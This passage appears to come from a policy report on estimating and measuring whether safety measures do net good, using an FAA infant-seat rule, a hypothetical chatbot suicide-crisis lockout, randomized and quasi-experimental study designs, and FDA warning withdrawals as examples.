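The FAA assumed that 14% of families would switch to driving, which is higher than all of these break-even shares, though Newman and colleagues thought the break-even share could be as high as 15%. The FAA's own figures give a much lower break-even. If 14% of families switching causes 72 deaths, about 0.2% switching would cause one, enough to cancel the one life saved. The FAA's break-even is lower because it expected fewer children to be saved, assumed riskier driving, and did not subtract the air deaths that families would avoid by driving.

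Flying has also become safer since the period Newman and colleagues studied. They used a rate of 27.7 deaths per 100 million passengers boarding, while the FAA reported a rate of 0.3 for the four years before its 2011 estimate. Seats would therefore save fewer infants, and the harm from even a few families driving instead could outweigh that benefit. So the FAA's decision looks right unless almost every family would pay the extra fare or stay at home.

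UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths than it prevents* (2003) quotes an editorial by the public health researcher David Bishai on why regulators might overlook road deaths. Bishai wrote that the photo of an infant killed in a car "will not haunt anybody in the world of aviation safety".

### Estimating a chatbot safeguard's net effect

A company could make the same kind of estimate before changing its chatbot. Suppose that, after a user's death, it considers a *lockout*. When software detects a possible suicidal crisis, the chatbot would end the conversation, show a crisis line's number and block the user for a day. All figures in this example are invented.

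An estimate starts with the baseline, which is how much of the targeted harm would happen without the safeguard. The software would flag 1,000,000 users a year, of whom 50,000 would really be in crisis. Without a lockout, 2% of those 50,000, or 1,000 people, would attempt suicide within a year. The lockout could not prevent all of these attempts, just as child seats could not prevent every infant death in a plane crash. Newman and colleagues counted only crashes that somebody survived, which accounted for 30% of deaths on American airlines.

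The next step is to list everyone the safeguard would affect. The software would also flag 950,000 people who are not in crisis, such as novelists, bereaved people and people worried about a friend. Others might hear about the lockout and stop confiding in the chatbot, and callers might wait longer if the crisis line became busier. The calculation below leaves out these last two groups, so it probably makes the lockout look slightly better than it is.

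The next step is to estimate what people in each group would do instead. Of the 50,000 in crisis, suppose 5,000 contact the crisis line, which halves their risk. Another 15,000 turn to a less safe chatbot, which raises their risk by 1 in 1,000. The remaining 30,000 talk to nobody, and their average risk stays the same because the chatbot had been helping some and harming others. Suppose also that among the 950,000 flagged by mistake, the lockout causes one extra suicide attempt for every 20,000 people, perhaps because some feel rejected and hide a later crisis.

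These are guesses, so each one needs a range:

| Group | People | Change in suicide attempts | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis, contact the crisis line | 5,000 | −50 | −80 to −20 |
| In crisis, turn to another chatbot | 15,000 | +15 | 0 to +45 |
| In crisis, talk to nobody | 30,000 | 0 | −30 to +60 |
| Not in crisis | 950,000 | +47.5 | +5 to +190 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | +12.5 | −105 to +275 |

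The central estimate is that the lockout does more harm than good, but it could also prevent many attempts. Either extreme total is unlikely because it would require every guess to be wrong in the same direction. The range is widest for people who are not in crisis, so the company would learn most by finding out how the lockout affects them.

The break-even point gives the company a more specific question. The lockout prevents 35 attempts among people in crisis, so it breaks even if it causes 35 among the others:

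**950,000 ÷ 35 = one extra attempt for every 27,000 people locked out by mistake**

The company could also calculate what share of people in crisis would have to contact the crisis line for the lockout to break even. The share would be 12.5%, rather than the assumed 10%, if the other guesses stayed the same and the extra callers would otherwise have talked to nobody.

The last step is to look for the narrowest version of the safeguard that keeps most of the benefit. Suppose the software gives a strong warning to 100,000 users, 30,000 of whom are in crisis, and a weak warning to the other 900,000, of whom only 20,000 are in crisis. Locking out only the first group would prevent 21 attempts among people in crisis and cause 3.5 among the others, a net reduction of 17.5. Compared with locking out all 1,000,000 users, this keeps 60% of the benefit and removes 93% of the harm.

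Under a narrower version of the child-seat rule, an airline could let parents bring a safety seat and use an empty place beside them without buying a ticket. Newman and colleagues report that the FAA had found this far better than a requirement because it would give families no reason to drive. It would protect fewer children when flights were full, and the FAA noted in 2011 that airlines were filling 83% of their seats.

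### When should a detector trigger an intervention?

The best point at which to intervene depends on how much good a correct intervention does and how much harm a mistaken one does. Let p be the probability that a user is really at risk, B the benefit of intervening if they are, and C the harm of intervening if they are not. B and C must be in the same units. The expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × C, so intervening does more good than harm when:

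**p × B > (1 − p) × C**

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, and therefore:

**p > C ÷ (B + C)**

In the example, a lockout prevents 0.7 attempts for every 1,000 people in crisis and causes 0.05 for every 1,000 people who are not. It therefore prevents more attempts than it causes only if more than 6.7% (0.05 ÷ 0.75) of the users locked out are in crisis. Only 5% of all flagged users are in crisis, so locking them all out increases attempts. The share is 30% among users with a strong warning and about 2% among those with a weak one, so a lockout reduces attempts only in the first group.

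A company that assumes mistaken lockouts do no harm sets C to zero, and the threshold falls to zero with it:

| Attempts caused per 1,000 mistaken lockouts (C) | Threshold for a lockout |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 50% |

With a threshold of zero, the company would lock out anyone with any chance of being in crisis. It would expect to prevent 35 attempts a year but would cause 12.5 more than it prevented.

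The company should also compare the lockout with gentler measures. Suppose that showing the crisis line's number and continuing to talk prevents 0.4 attempts per 1,000 people in crisis and causes 0.005 per 1,000 others. That measure is worth using above a threshold of 1.2%. Compared with it, a lockout prevents an extra 0.3 attempts and causes an extra 0.045, so the lockout becomes the better choice only above this threshold:

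**0.045 ÷ (0.3 + 0.045) = 13%**

The company should therefore lock out users whose warning is strong and show the number to those whose warning is weak. Together, these measures would prevent about 21 attempts a year.

The result depends on the lockout helping people in crisis on average, and it may not. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a conversation may itself do harm if it abandons someone in crisis. In the example, if losing the conversation raised the risk for the 30,000 who talk to nobody by only 1.2 in 1,000, that increase would cancel the whole benefit. B would then be zero, and no probability would justify a lockout.

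The probability also has to be accurate. Among users to whom the software gives a 30% chance of being in crisis, about 30 in every 100 should be in crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move towards a crisis and back within one conversation, so even an accurate figure can quickly go out of date.

### What can tests reveal before launch?

Researchers can run thousands of conversations with simulated users without putting anyone in danger. These tests can show how often the software misses a simulated crisis, whether it mistakes a novelist for someone at risk, and whether the chatbot sends the right message. They reveal little about B or C, since a simulated user cannot call a crisis line, confide in a friend or hide a later crisis.

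Clinicians can read real or simulated conversations and judge which users seem to be in crisis, and the company can check the software's probabilities against those judgments. Clinicians may also spot a message likely to shame someone. But they often disagree with one another, as they did when judging OpenAI's responses, and a reply that sounds right to a clinician may still not lead a user to seek help.

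For their primer, Saltz and Leibowicz consulted people who had lived through a suicidal crisis. Such people can point out reactions that a company has overlooked, such as a fear of crisis lines. Their accounts are most useful for listing who a safeguard will affect and how those people might react. The accounts cannot show how common each reaction is, and they leave out everyone who did not survive.

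Surveying more people would help only partly, because their answers may not match what they later do. Newman and colleagues raised this problem with asking parents whether they would drive. They also expected the answers to depend heavily on how the survey described the benefits of child seats.

A small pilot shows what real users do. If 100 out of 1,000 users in crisis contacted the crisis line, the company could be fairly confident that the true share was between 8% and 12%, a range just below the 12.5% needed to break even.

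A pilot could not measure the rare harm from mistaken lockouts. When an event does not happen at all among a number of people, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 divided by that number. Suppose that 5,000 people were locked out by mistake and none attempted suicide:

**3 ÷ 5,000 = about 1 in 1,700**

That is 16 times the break-even rate of 1 in 27,000. To rule out a rate above break-even, the company would need about 81,000 mistaken lockouts with no suicide attempts, far more than a small pilot could include. It could instead measure a more common outcome, such as whether users stop mentioning distress, but that would only be a proxy.

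A pilot also cannot show what happens once everyone knows about a safeguard. News coverage of the antidepressant warnings seems to have affected adults whom the warnings did not cover, and a small trial would have missed that. The company would have to keep measuring the lockout's effects after the launch, ideally by introducing it to randomly chosen users first.

### Does this delay urgent protection?

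In the chatbot example, the narrower lockout prevents 17.5 attempts a year, so during a 90-day wait for better evidence, there would be about four attempts that the lockout could have prevented.

A rough estimate doesn't have to take long. Newman and colleagues made theirs mostly with published figures and ordinary spreadsheet software. They advised against more research because they thought it had almost no chance of changing the answer. Some decisions hardly need an estimate. If a chatbot gives suicidal users dangerous instructions, its developers should stop this immediately, since users lose very little without those instructions.

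When a safeguard is urgent but its net effect is uncertain, a company can introduce it temporarily and set a review date. In the table's worst case, the full lockout would cause 275 extra attempts a year. Ending it after 90 days would limit the total to about 68, though some harm might continue if users had already lost trust in the chatbot.

Before the launch, the company should decide what to measure and what result would make it withdraw the safeguard. The safeguard should also end automatically unless someone makes a case for keeping it. Otherwise managers may leave it in place because they fear blame for the next death. Legislators can similarly write a review date into a law.

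A review date is useful only if someone collects the evidence in time. The FAA chose to educate parents about child seats instead of requiring their use, but the NTSB pointed out in 2021 that the FAA had not evaluated the campaign's effects, so it was hard to tell whether more parents had begun to use the seats.

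## How can net effects be measured after a safeguard is introduced?

To measure a safeguard's net effect, a company has to estimate what would have happened to the same users without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers compare those users with similar people who did not get the safeguard. Study designs differ mainly in how they find the comparison group.

### Randomised holdout groups

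The most reliable method is a randomised experiment. A company gives a new safeguard to most users, temporarily withholds it from a randomly chosen *holdout group*, and compares the two groups. With enough users, the groups will be nearly identical even in ways nobody recorded, so any difference too large to be chance probably comes from the safeguard. Internet companies already test ordinary features this way. Twitter, for example, kept nearly two million daily users on a feed without personalised ranking.

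Randomisation can reveal unexpected harm. Between 2015 and 2018, four American health systems randomly assigned 18,882 outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of two programmes delivered mainly through online messages. One programme offered help from a care manager, and the other taught four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, such as mindfulness and paced breathing.

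*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports that, in groups of about 6,200 patients each, 206 of those offered the skills training harmed themselves within 18 months, compared with 162 in usual care. The risk was 29% higher with the training (97.5% confidence interval 2% to 64%), while care management made no detectable difference. Only 39% of the patients offered the training actively took part, but the researchers counted everyone offered it, because people who choose to take part may differ from those who don't.

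The evidence of harm is not overwhelming, because the increase was not statistically significant when the researchers counted only severe self-harm or when they included a wider range of injuries. According to Psychiatric News (2022), Gregory Simon and colleagues, who ran the trial, concluded that these programmes had no benefit over usual care, but that this was no argument against other efforts to identify and address suicide risk.

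A comparison with a holdout group will miss harm that affects both groups, for example if news coverage makes people in both stop confiding in a chatbot. Comparing only users whom the software flags as at risk after the safeguard begins is also a mistake. If the safeguard makes some users hide their distress, the software will flag fewer of them, and the flagged users in the two groups will no longer be alike.

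A service that cannot tell its users apart can randomise by day instead of by user. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) describes a test on an anonymous search engine that blocks searches for child sexual abuse material. The warning shown for such searches varied randomly by day, and every redesigned message led to more clicks on help resources than a neutral one. This design is poor at detecting lasting effects because the same person may see different messages on different days.

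### Staged rollout in random order

Even if everyone must eventually get a safeguard, a company or government can randomise who gets it first. In 2018 the US Veterans Health Administration ordered its medical centres to review the care of patients with opioid prescriptions whom its software rated in the top 1% for risk of an overdose or suicide-related event. It later extended the order to the top 5%, beginning at randomly chosen centres in February 2019 and at the others that August. According to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*, half the centres also received notices promising extra support and oversight if they did too few reviews, which also let researchers test how to enforce the order.

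Among the 44,042 patients affected by the timing of the extension, 29.8% of those under the wider order received a review, compared with 4.2% of the others. Patients under the wider order had 22% lower odds of dying within about four months. That result depends heavily on statistical adjustment, since the raw death rate was slightly higher with the wider order (6.9%) than without it (6.7%). A staged rollout requires adjustment because most of the data on people with the safeguard come from later months, when other things may have changed.

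The same rollout may have harmed a different group. *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients* (2023) examined 28,251 patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder. At centres under the wider order, their odds of dying within 90 days were 74% higher (95% confidence interval 6% to 187%). Among patients who had been receiving opioids but got no prescription after the diagnosis, the odds were nearly six times as high. Researchers chose to look at those patients only after the trial, and recorded overdoses and other serious events did not rise significantly, so it is unclear how the order could have caused the deaths. Still, someone who saw only the first result would have concluded that the order saved lives and missed this possible harm.

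### Comparison with unaffected groups or places

Legislators rarely randomise their laws, so researchers often compare people affected by a law with people elsewhere:

**estimated effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group**

Subtracting the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that adopted the safeguard removes lasting differences between the groups and the effects of anything that influenced both equally. The result is wrong if the groups would have changed by different amounts without the safeguard.

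Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used this design to study state laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub responded by blocking everyone in most of those states, while some of its competitors ignored the laws. Brown and colleagues had browsing records from about 550,000 people. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the leading sites:

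- 50 stayed on sites that ignored the laws.
- 30 continued on the blocked sites through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location.
- 10 moved from the blocked sites to sites that ignored the laws.
- 10 disappeared.

Traffic counts based on users' apparent location would have missed the 30 hours that continued through VPNs, so they would have shown a drop of 40 hours instead of 10. The panel included only adults and missed private browsing, so it cannot show how much the laws protected children.

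If a safeguard applies only above a certain level of risk, people above that level can also be compared with people just below it. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans* compared veterans in the top 0.1% for predicted suicide risk, who were covered by a prevention programme, with those in the next 0.2%, using death certificates from before and after the programme began. A company could study parental alerts in the same way, but the comparison would be misleading if risk was already changing faster in the higher-risk group.

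Researchers without company data can imitate a trial by describing the experiment they would have run, then finding people in existing records who fit each group. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, using three waves of a survey of American adults. But people who choose to use AI may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

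### Synthetic controls

If only one state adopts a law, there may be no other state similar enough to compare it with. A *synthetic control* is a weighted average of several unaffected places, weighted to match the affected place's past. In an invented example, a state's rate of some harm was 12 before its law. Two other states had rates of 10 and 15, so an average weighted 60% to the first and 40% to the second also gives 12. After the law, their rates are 11 and 14, and the same weights give 12.2. If the affected state's rate is now 11.5, the estimated effect of the law is −0.7.

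A mixture of states that matches well for years can still stop matching for reasons unrelated to the law. Researchers can also try different states and periods until they get a result they like. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, a study of the same age-check laws, by registering their plan in advance and running many reasonable versions of the analysis.

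The preprint *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* reported that Google searches for the main site that complied with age-verification laws fell by 51%. Searches for a site that did not comply rose by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%. These figures show that people looked for ways around the laws, but they are percentages of different totals, so they can't be used to measure how much use of pornography fell overall.

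### Simple before-and-after counts

The weakest design compares the number of harms before and after a safeguard is introduced. Anything else that changed at the same time can distort the result. In the test of ChatGPT for Teens, for example, OpenAI may also have altered the underlying model. An interrupted time series is better because it accounts for the earlier trend.

Before-and-after comparisons can also overstate the benefit of reactive safeguards, because people adopt them after something unusually bad. Suppose a company normally records about 10 serious incidents a month, but one month it records 18 by chance and adds a safeguard. It would probably record about 10 the next month even if the safeguard did nothing, and it could then report a 44% fall.

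*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) describes a pilot of a mental health chatbot whose participants began with an average depression score of 15.45 out of 27. Many people with scores that high would probably feel somewhat better a few weeks later without a chatbot, just as some callers to crisis lines would have felt better without calling.

### Outcomes that should stay the same

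Researchers can test a comparison by checking an outcome the safeguard should not affect, called a *negative control*. Suppose hospital visits for self-harm fall by 8% in states that adopt a chatbot law, compared with other states. If visits for appendicitis also fall by 8%, something other than the law, such as hospital closures, probably explains both declines. Accidental deaths were a negative control in the study that produced the estimate of nearly 6,000 deaths from the antidepressant warnings.

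Negative controls also help when a safeguard changes what doctors record. If crisis referrals lead more people to see a doctor, recorded self-harm may rise even though actual self-harm does not. A rise in diagnoses of an unrelated minor illness would suggest that the extra visits explain the increase. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* cautions that this works only if better detection is the main suspected source of bias. Deaths are less vulnerable to this bias because officials record them whether or not the person had seen a doctor.

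Passing such a test does not prove that a result is sound. *Negative controls* notes that two opposite biases can cancel out, and that a false effect on the control may come from a problem that doesn't affect the main result. *Negative controls and how to use them* recommends deciding in advance which biases to look for and which way they would push the result.

### How many users does a test need?

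Suicide is rare enough that even a good design needs an enormous number of people. Let p₁ be the yearly risk without the safeguard and p₂ the risk with it. For rare events, the number needed is approximately:

**people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a safeguard with no effect would produce a false positive in 5% of tests. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year and a safeguard that prevents a tenth of them:

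**2.8² × (0.00014 + 0.000126) ÷ 0.000014² = about 10.6 million**

Over a year, about 1,490 people would die in the holdout group and 1,341 in the other group. Chance would typically shift this gap of 149 deaths by about 53, so the difference would usually be detectable.

| Fall in suicides to detect | People per group, followed for a year |
|---|---|
| 5% | 43.7 million |
| 10% | 10.6 million |
| 20% | 2.5 million |
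| 50% | 340,000 |

Detecting a 10% fall in suicides would take 10.6 million people per group, more than a drug trial can recruit. Even among 18,882 patients with frequent suicidal thoughts, one trial recorded only 45 deaths from self-harm. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could supply groups that large, but a safeguard may not reduce suicides by as much as 10%. If users who reveal suicidal thoughts account for 30% of the suicides, and a safeguard prevents a tenth of those deaths, the total falls by only 3%. Detecting that would take about 123 million people per group.

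The company could instead randomise users when its software first flags them, and measure suicide attempts. If 2% of flagged users would attempt suicide within a year, detecting a 10% fall would require about 73,000 users per group. OpenAI estimates that over a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, so enough users would be available. But this smaller test would miss harm to users the software never flagged, including those who had stopped confiding in the chatbot.

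### How can a company learn what happened to users?

When a user stops writing to a chatbot, the company doesn't see whether they died, recovered or switched to another app. The health systems in the 18,882-patient trial could match their patients with state death records, but a chatbot company may not know its users' real names.

With users' consent, a company could send their identifying details and assigned groups to an independent research organization, which would match them with health and death records and return only totals. Matching would be imperfect, and if it captured only 60% of the deaths in each group, the test would need about 18 million people per group instead of 10.6 million.

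Needing consent also makes a large test harder. If 5% of users agreed to the matching, the company would have to ask about 425 million people to get two groups of 10.6 million, and those who agreed might not be typical. Stamatis and colleagues audited Ash conversations that had no identifying details, so they could not have learned from the transcripts alone whether anyone later attempted suicide.

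Researchers can survey users about what they did next. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), 16% of people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis said they simply went to sleep afterwards. One of them had been frustrated that the chatbot kept suggesting a helpline. A count of calls to crisis lines would have missed these people, though sleep may have helped some of them get through the night safely.

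Surveys can't reach anyone who has died, but their main weakness is that many people don't answer. Only 37% of the Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* completed the second survey, so the researchers had to adjust statistically for who dropped out.

A company needs far fewer people to measure an intermediate outcome, such as contact with a crisis line, than a final one. The crisis line could give each randomly assigned group its own link or phone number, then report total contacts without identifying anyone. These totals would show whether people sought help but not whether the help worked, so they have some of the same weaknesses as the drug-poisoning measure in the antidepressant studies.

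### Tests that AI companies have published

The closest published example comes from Koko, a company that runs an app where users help one another with distress. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested a way to persuade users to contact crisis services. Morris co-founded Koko.

In 2017 the company randomly divided 39,450 new users into two groups. Its software, with help from human moderators, later identified 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis, and all 1,580 saw a list of crisis services. Those in the test group were also asked how likely they were to use one. If they said they were unlikely to, the app asked what was stopping them and responded to their concern. For example, it told users who were afraid of the police that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

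Among people who answered a follow-up question several hours later, 48.9% of the test group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others. The chatbots tested by Nepal and colleagues rarely asked what was keeping people from getting help, and Koko's result suggests that asking may be worthwhile.

Only 41% of the 1,580 people answered the follow-up, and those at high risk seemed somewhat less likely to reply. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as not having used a service, the rates of use are 20.5% in the test group and 16.1% in the comparison group. The difference would disappear if 30% of the people missing from the test group and 37% of those missing from the comparison group had used a service. Jaroszewski and colleagues did not measure whether anyone became less suicidal.

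OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a randomised trial of user outcomes, though it tested product features rather than a safeguard. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab had nearly 1,000 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, with text or different voices and with different kinds of conversation. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, less dependence, so measuring only one of these would have been misleading.

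*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of the well-being app Flourish, measured how users fared, but it tested the whole app rather than a single safeguard. No large chatbot company seems to have published a randomised test of a suicide safeguard that measured what happened to users afterwards.

### What to record besides the target harm

A test meant to find the net effect must look for countervailing risks as well as the target risk.

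| Possible side effect | What to measure in both groups | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users leave | How many stop using the service, and how many of them had recently been distressed | Some may have left because they felt better |
| Users stop confiding | Answers to a confidential survey, compared with how often users mention distress in chats | People who hide distress from a chatbot may hide it from a survey too |
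| Users move to other services | Browsing or app records from volunteers | Volunteers may differ from other users, and the records may miss private browsing |
| The safeguard affects people it was not meant for | Complaints, lost access and distress among adults mistaken for minors or users wrongly flagged | The harm to each person may be too small to detect, even if the total is large |
| Users rely less on other people | Time spent with friends and family, and contact with professionals | Users may misremember |

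If the survey shows equal distress in both groups, but people in the group with the safeguard mention their distress less often in chats, they have probably learned to keep quiet because of the safeguard.

Measuring these effects can itself reduce users' privacy. In research by OpenAI and MIT, software classified nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and kept only the labels, and no human read the conversations. This method can count how often users mention distress, but it can't show what they did after closing the app.

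### Is it fair to withhold a safeguard at random?

An obvious objection to using a holdout group is that a company should not leave people unprotected for research. If someone in the group died, their family could reasonably ask why the company had chosen that person at random to go without a safeguard it already had. Users may also not have knowingly agreed to take part.

The objection is decisive if the safeguard clearly works. No company should run a holdout to find out whether its chatbot should stop encouraging suicide. But if nobody knows whether a safeguard does more good than harm, people in the holdout group are not clearly worse off than those who receive it. In the 18,882-patient trial, the patients who were not offered skills training seem to have fared better than those who were. A company that gives an untested safeguard to everyone is also experimenting on its users, but without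 a comparison group to show whether the safeguard is hurting them.

Random order is also fair when a gradual rollout is unavoidable. If a company has enough reviewers to handle alerts for only a tenth of linked families, the rest have to wait, and a lottery favours nobody. They get the alerts later, once the company has had a chance to find out whether the alerts do harm.

The holdout group should keep its existing protections. In Jaroszewski and colleagues' study, everyone Koko flagged saw the list of crisis services. Users who said they were very likely to use one went straight to the list, because the researchers thought it unethical to delay them. An independent committee should also be able to stop a test early if one group is doing much worse.

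It is harder to decide how to handle consent. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* describes the plan for the 18,882-patient trial. Researchers would assign patients automatically from their health records and would not contact those in the usual-care group. This avoided studying only volunteers, but many patients did not know they were in a trial. Koko relied on terms and conditions that allowed it to share users' posts for research. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledged that how much to tell users about such experiments was still an open question.

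A company could tell all users that it tests safety features at random, explain what data it collects, and let them refuse to have their records matched. Teenagers need particular care, since they may not understand what they are agreeing to, and asking a parent's permission could reveal that a child is in distress. OpenAI and MIT excluded anyone who said they were under 18. That avoided the problem but left out the age group for whom companies have since introduced many of their strictest safeguards.

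## How are harmful safeguards found out and withdrawn?

Somebody has to take the risk of withdrawing a safeguard, even when there is good evidence that it does harm. If a regulator removed a suicide warning from a drug that a million Americans take, about 12 of them would die by suicide in the next month at the national rate, even if the removal had no effect. Reporters could blame the removal for every death, and the patients it helped would be much harder to find.

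Safeguards also gain supporters over time. Auditors and software firms earn money by helping companies comply. A large company that has already paid to comply may want to keep a rule that imposes the same cost on new competitors. Families who campaigned for a measure after a death may see its removal as a betrayal.

The FDA has nevertheless withdrawn or cut back three well-known drug safeguards since 2016, after seven, ten and 22 years.

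### Varenicline

In 2009 the FDA put a boxed warning on varenicline, an anti-smoking drug, after reports of suicidal tendencies, hostility and depression in patients (Perrone, 2016, *US drops bold warning from anti-smoking pills Chantix, Zyban*). These reports were hard to interpret because nicotine withdrawal can itself cause anxiety and depression. The FDA therefore asked the makers of varenicline and bupropion, another anti-smoking drug with a boxed warning, to run a large randomised trial.

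The trial, called EAGLES, recruited 8,144 smokers in 16 countries, and 8,058 of them took at least one dose. About half had a psychiatric disorder. Researchers randomly assigned them to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo for 12 weeks, then followed them for another 12. Participants also took dummy versions of the other treatments, so neither they nor the researchers knew which treatment they were getting.

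Suicide is too rare to measure in a trial of this size, so the researchers counted people who had at least one of 16 kinds of psychiatric problem, from panic to suicidal behaviour, that was serious enough to interfere with daily life. They expected this to happen to 3.5% of smokers without a psychiatric disorder and 7% of those with one. They calculated that about 2,000 people per treatment would be enough to detect a 75% increase.

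The table shows the percentage-point difference from placebo in the share of people affected, using figures from *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events from varenicline* (Beard, Jackson and colleagues, 2021).

| Treatment | Smokers without a psychiatric disorder | Smokers with a psychiatric disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Varenicline | −1.1 | +1.6 |
| Bupropion | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| Nicotine patch | +0.1 | +0.3 |

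None of these differences was statistically significant, but a trial can miss a real effect, so Beard and colleagues compared how well the data fitted a large increase in risk and no increase. Among smokers without a psychiatric disorder, the varenicline results were about 12 times as likely if the drug had no effect as if it greatly increased risk. Among those with a disorder, they were only about twice as likely, which is weak evidence. Given the standard error, the true difference in this group could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 3.6. For severe problems alone, the evidence that varenicline caused no increase was strong in both groups.

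Ten of the FDA's advisers voted to remove the boxed warning, four to change it and five to keep it, The Hospitalist reported. The FDA removed it in December 2016, after European regulators had dropped their own warning.

Pfizer, which made varenicline and helped pay for the trial, had fought the warning for years, according to Keown's *FDA Drops Black Box Warning on Pfizer's Anti-Smoking Drug Chantix* (2016). The company's interest is a reason to examine the trial closely, but the trial's design left little room for bias in who received which drug. The result for bupropion is less certain. A later review, *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, counted psychiatric problems of any severity and found that bupropion increased them.

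The trial showed that the risk that prompted the varenicline warning was smaller than officials had feared. It did not measure how many smokers the warning had deterred, but anyone who avoided the drug because of the warning missed out on the most effective treatment in the trial.

No trial comparable to EAGLES has tested whether antidepressants raise young people's risk of suicide. A trial of the same size could detect a large rise in suicidal thoughts and behaviour, but earlier trials have already found one. Even if one in 1,000 depressed teenagers died by suicide each year (an invented figure), detecting a 75% increase in deaths would take about 38,000 people per group, 19 times as many as in each EAGLES group. Researchers would also hesitate to give severely depressed teenagers a placebo for a year. EAGLES excluded smokers at high risk of harming themselves.

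Such a trial would also test the drugs rather than the warning. To test the warning, researchers would have to randomise who sees it, which is hardly possible once it is widely known.

### Clozapine

Clozapine is generally considered the most effective drug for schizophrenia, and it reduces the risk of suicide more than other antipsychotics do, according to The Medical Letter. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. Regular blood tests can detect it early.

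In 2015 the FDA replaced the manufacturers' patient registries with one national programme. Doctors, pharmacies and patients all had to enrol, and a pharmacy could not dispense the drug until the doctor had reported a blood test result. A missing form could therefore keep a very ill patient from getting the drug.

The FDA began a full review of its clozapine safety programme in 2023, as part of its regular review of all such programmes (FDA, *Information on Clozapine*, 2025). Patients' advocates had also campaigned for the programme's removal (Psychiatric News, *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS*, 2025). The agency supported three studies of how often patients developed neutropenia and whether doctors were doing the blood tests. The studies used data from a research hospital, the Veterans Health Administration and the FDA's own drug safety system.

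In November 2024 the FDA took the findings to a public meeting of outside advisers, where patients and carers said the programme sometimes kept them from getting the drug. The advisers generally wanted the blood tests to continue but thought the reporting and compulsory training were no longer necessary. In February 2025 the FDA stopped expecting people to take part, and it formally ended the programme on 13 June.

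The FDA (2025) concluded that clozapine still carried a risk of neutropenia but that doctors understood this risk much better than when the drug was approved in 1989. It removed the part of the safeguard that blocked treatment, but kept the boxed warning and still recommends the tests that detect neutropenia. The FDA did not estimate how many patients had gone without clozapine because of the programme, or how many doctors would test less often once the programme ended.

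### Menopausal hormone therapy

In the 1990s more than a quarter of American women took estrogen, partly because doctors thought it prevented heart disease. In 2002 a study of more than 26,000 women linked two kinds of hormone pill to strokes, blood clots and breast cancer. Prescriptions then fell sharply, even among younger women going through menopause. The FDA added a boxed warning in 2003, so the warning cannot have caused the initial fall, although it may have kept use low afterwards.

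Later analysis found that women in their 70s who took estrogen-based drugs had an increased risk of heart problems, but women in their 50s did not (Perrone (2025), in *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*). Steven Fleischman, president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, said he could spend half an hour explaining the treatment to a patient, who would then read the warning at the pharmacy and "just get scared".

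On 10 November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from more than 20 menopausal hormone therapy products. It kept a boxed warning about cancer of the lining of the uterus. By February 2026, 29 companies had submitted new labels and the FDA had approved the first six, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Approves Labeling Changes to Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products*.

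Much of the criticism concerned how the FDA had made its decision. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, had praised hormone therapy in a book before taking the job. He invited a dozen doctors and researchers instead of convening the agency's standing advisers. Most of the invitees strongly favoured the drugs, and many prescribed them or consulted for their makers. Makary said that formal advisory meetings were "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive".

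None of the studies that officials cited for removing the boxed warning from hormone therapy was a large, randomised, placebo-controlled trial, according to the law firm Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy*. Doctors had long asked the FDA to remove the warning from creams and other local treatments, but the decision also covered pills and patches that send hormones throughout the body (Gaffney, 2025, *In an unconventional process, FDA reverses a decades-old warning for hormone therapy*).

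The decision may still have been right. JoAnn Manson, one of the experts whose work led to the original warning, thought Makary had overstated the drugs' benefits but supported the removal because the boxed warning had frightened women of all ages. A public meeting would have let critics test the evidence for each product and age group. Without one, a later commissioner who distrusts the decision could more easily reverse it, and patients have less reason to believe either commissioner.

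### What makes correction possible

The FDA examined the clozapine programme because it regularly reviews such programmes. A *review date* requires someone to review a safeguard even if nobody is complaining. An *expiry date*, or sunset clause, ends the safeguard unless officials or legislators renew it.

Companies and agencies can supply the evidence for a review by publishing their results, including unfavourable ones, and by giving outside researchers access to the data. These researchers can look for harms that the safeguard's designers have not thought of or would prefer not to find.

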